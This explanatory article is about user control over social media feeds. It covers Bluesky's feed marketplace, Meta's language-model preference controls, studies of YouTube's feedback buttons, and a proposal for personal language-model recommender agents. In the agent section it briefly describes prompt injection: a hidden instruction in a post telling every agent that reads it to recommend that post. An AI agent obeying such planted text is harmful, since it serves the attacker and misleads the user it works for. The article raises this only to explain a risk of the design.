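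Bluesky avoids much of this problem because its posts are public. Anyone can write a program that selects and orders posts, and Bluesky's app will display them in that order. Users can subscribe to several of these feeds and switch between them. According to ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, Bluesky calls this an "open marketplace of feeds". The centre suggests that a news organisation could offer a feed of verified reporting and a university could offer one of research. This also let Brady's team test its "diversified" feed without asking Bluesky to change its own feeds.

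A marketplace of feeds can still become concentrated. In *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024), Balduf and colleagues found that one outside service, Skyfeed, hosted most of the custom feeds. Skyfeed's users write their own rules, so it doesn't decide what they see in the way Facebook does, but many feeds would vanish if it closed.

Developers can't count on the largest platforms to allow even a tool that empties the feed. In 2024 Ethan Zuckerman, a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, asked an American court to declare that he could lawfully release a browser extension that would let users unfollow everyone on Facebook at once. Meta had earlier threatened the maker of a similar tool. The judge dismissed the case as premature because Zuckerman hadn't built the extension yet.

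### Telling the platform what to show

Platforms have begun to offer users some choice over their feeds while keeping control themselves. On 13 October 2026 Meta announced controls that let Facebook users describe their interests and complaints in their own words. Trattner reports that a language model interprets what they write. Meta says recommendations can change within the same session, but it combines users' instructions with the signals it already has about them.

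This matters when someone's later behaviour conflicts with an instruction. Suppose a woman asks for fewer disaster videos, and Facebook responds by subtracting 1.5 points from each one's score. A typical disaster video scores 3 for her and a cookery video scores 2, so the penalty lowers the disaster video to 1.5 and puts it second. Then an earthquake hits the city where her sister lives, and she watches everything she can find about it. The predicted score for disaster videos rises to 4, or 2.5 after the penalty, so they return to the top of her feed even though she never withdrew her request and Facebook still applies the penalty.

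Trattner, who studies news recommenders, thinks an explicit pause or removal should last as long as the platform said it would unless the user changes it, so reading one article shouldn't cancel a month's pause. He would let "show less" remain flexible if people know what it means. He also wants people to be able to suspend one inferred interest without losing the others, and to learn what will replace it. Instagram's reset button instead clears everything, and the system then starts learning from behaviour again.

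His proposal is right about explicit requests, because a company that asks people what they want and then follows their clicks instead is only pretending to ask. But the system has to recognise the topic. If its classifier can't tell an earthquake from a report on building standards, the app will show some videos people asked not to see and hide some useful news. The woman may also be glad to see earthquake videos that week, so the app could ask whether she wants to lift the pause.

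### Do people use the controls, and do they work?

Studies of YouTube's older buttons show why promises need testing. For *Does This Button Work?*, published in 2022, Mozilla recruited more than 22,000 volunteers, who installed a browser extension with a button for rejecting videos. Pressing it sent YouTube a different kind of feedback for each group, and none at all for a control group. Mozilla then estimated how many similar videos each kind of feedback had prevented YouTube from recommending:

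| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

YouTube replied that its controls deliberately don't block whole topics or viewpoints, because that could create echo chambers. Avoiding echo chambers is a reasonable aim for political news, but it is a poor reason to keep showing surgery videos to someone who doesn't want them.

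Liu, Wu and Resnick got a much better result for the "Not interested" button in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023). They programmed automated accounts to watch many videos on one topic and then try to get rid of it. Pressing the button repeatedly removed an average of 88% of the topic's videos from the home page, but none of the methods tested had much effect on the suggestions beside a video. The accounts were unusually persistent and had only one interest to erase, so the 88% probably reflects ideal conditions, and Mozilla's 11% is closer to what an ordinary person should expect.

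Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube, and 44% didn't know the "Not interested" button existed. Of those who did know, 83% had used it. Many people apparently want controls but haven't found them, which supports Australia's plan to show everyone the choice.

### An agent that works for the user

In *The Moral Case for Using Language Model Agents for Recommendation* (2024), Lazar, Luke Thorburn, Tian Jin and Luca Belli propose going further than Meta's controls by giving each person a language-model agent that looks for content across the internet. People would tell their agent in ordinary language what they want and why, and it would read posts and articles to find good matches.

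Such an agent could work without records of what millions of other people clicked on, because it can judge an article from its text. It could also ask questions, such as whether a man who wants "less politics" also wants to lose news about his children's school. The paper argues that this would reduce surveillance, move power from platforms to users and help people act on their considered aims.

They also list obstacles. An agent can't read the whole internet, so something else must first pick a few hundred candidates, and whoever runs that step can keep items out. Reading also takes a lot of computing. If a user opens the app ten times a day and her agent reads 500 posts of 100 words on each visit, it must process half a million words a day for one person. Somebody could also hide an instruction in a post telling every agent that reads the post to recommend it, an attack known as prompt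 injection.

The proposal removes the conflict of interest only if the agent's maker is independent. A company that runs a popular agent and sells advertisements would have the same motive as the platform, and would also hold a record of its users' hopes and worries in their own words. Users could switch agents more easily than they could leave Facebook, because their friends wouldn't have to move with them. But an agent that has learned a user's tastes over five years will be hard to give up unless she can take that information with her.

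An agent that faithfully follows its user's wishes may also narrow the range of political views they see, as language models did when researchers asked them only to match people's interests on YouTube. It will certainly do so for anyone who wants to hear only from their own side.

### What choice leaves undecided

When people can choose their feed, whoever sets the default has a lot of power. After Apple made iPhone apps ask permission to track people in 2021, most people refused, although far fewer had found the old setting and turned tracking off. A prompt can change what people do, but some people will close it without reading it. Suppose 10 million Australians see the government's notice, 2 million choose the following-only feed, 3 million choose recommendations and 5 million close the box. With these same choices, 20% will have a following-only feed if closing the box leaves recommendations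 on, and 70% will if closing it turns them off, as the Greens' proposal for an opt-in feed would imply.

Defaults matter most for people who are least likely to protect themselves online. Trattner says that better controls can't replace safe defaults for those who never open the settings, just as companies can't rely on user-set filters as their only protection. Australia's September draft treated age groups differently for this reason. According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), platforms would have had to remove recommenders for under-16s, while the duty to protect people from harmful design would not have covered recommenders for adults.

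A person can also choose a feed that harms somebody else. If 300 people in a town of 10,000 picked a feed full of false rumours about a local mosque, the other 9,700 could switch recommendations off and the worshippers would be no safer. Middleware might make this worse by giving the 300 a service designed for them, though it would also stop one company's mistake from reaching the whole town. Scimex (2026) published one expert's warning that online harm also comes from peer pressure, communities and people's own choices, none of which a new feed removes. A law against threats would protect the worshippers better than any feed setting.

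Switching recommendation off doesn't get rid of ranking. A chronological feed puts the newest posts first, so accounts that post more often get more attention. Suppose a woman follows 50 friends who each post once a week and one news outlet that posts 40 times a day. The outlet supplies 280 of the 330 posts in her feed each week. If she reads the latest 20 posts each day, about three of them will be from friends, although she may have chosen the feed to keep up with them. She could unfollow the outlet, or ask for one post from each friend before any news, but then she would be designing her own ranking.
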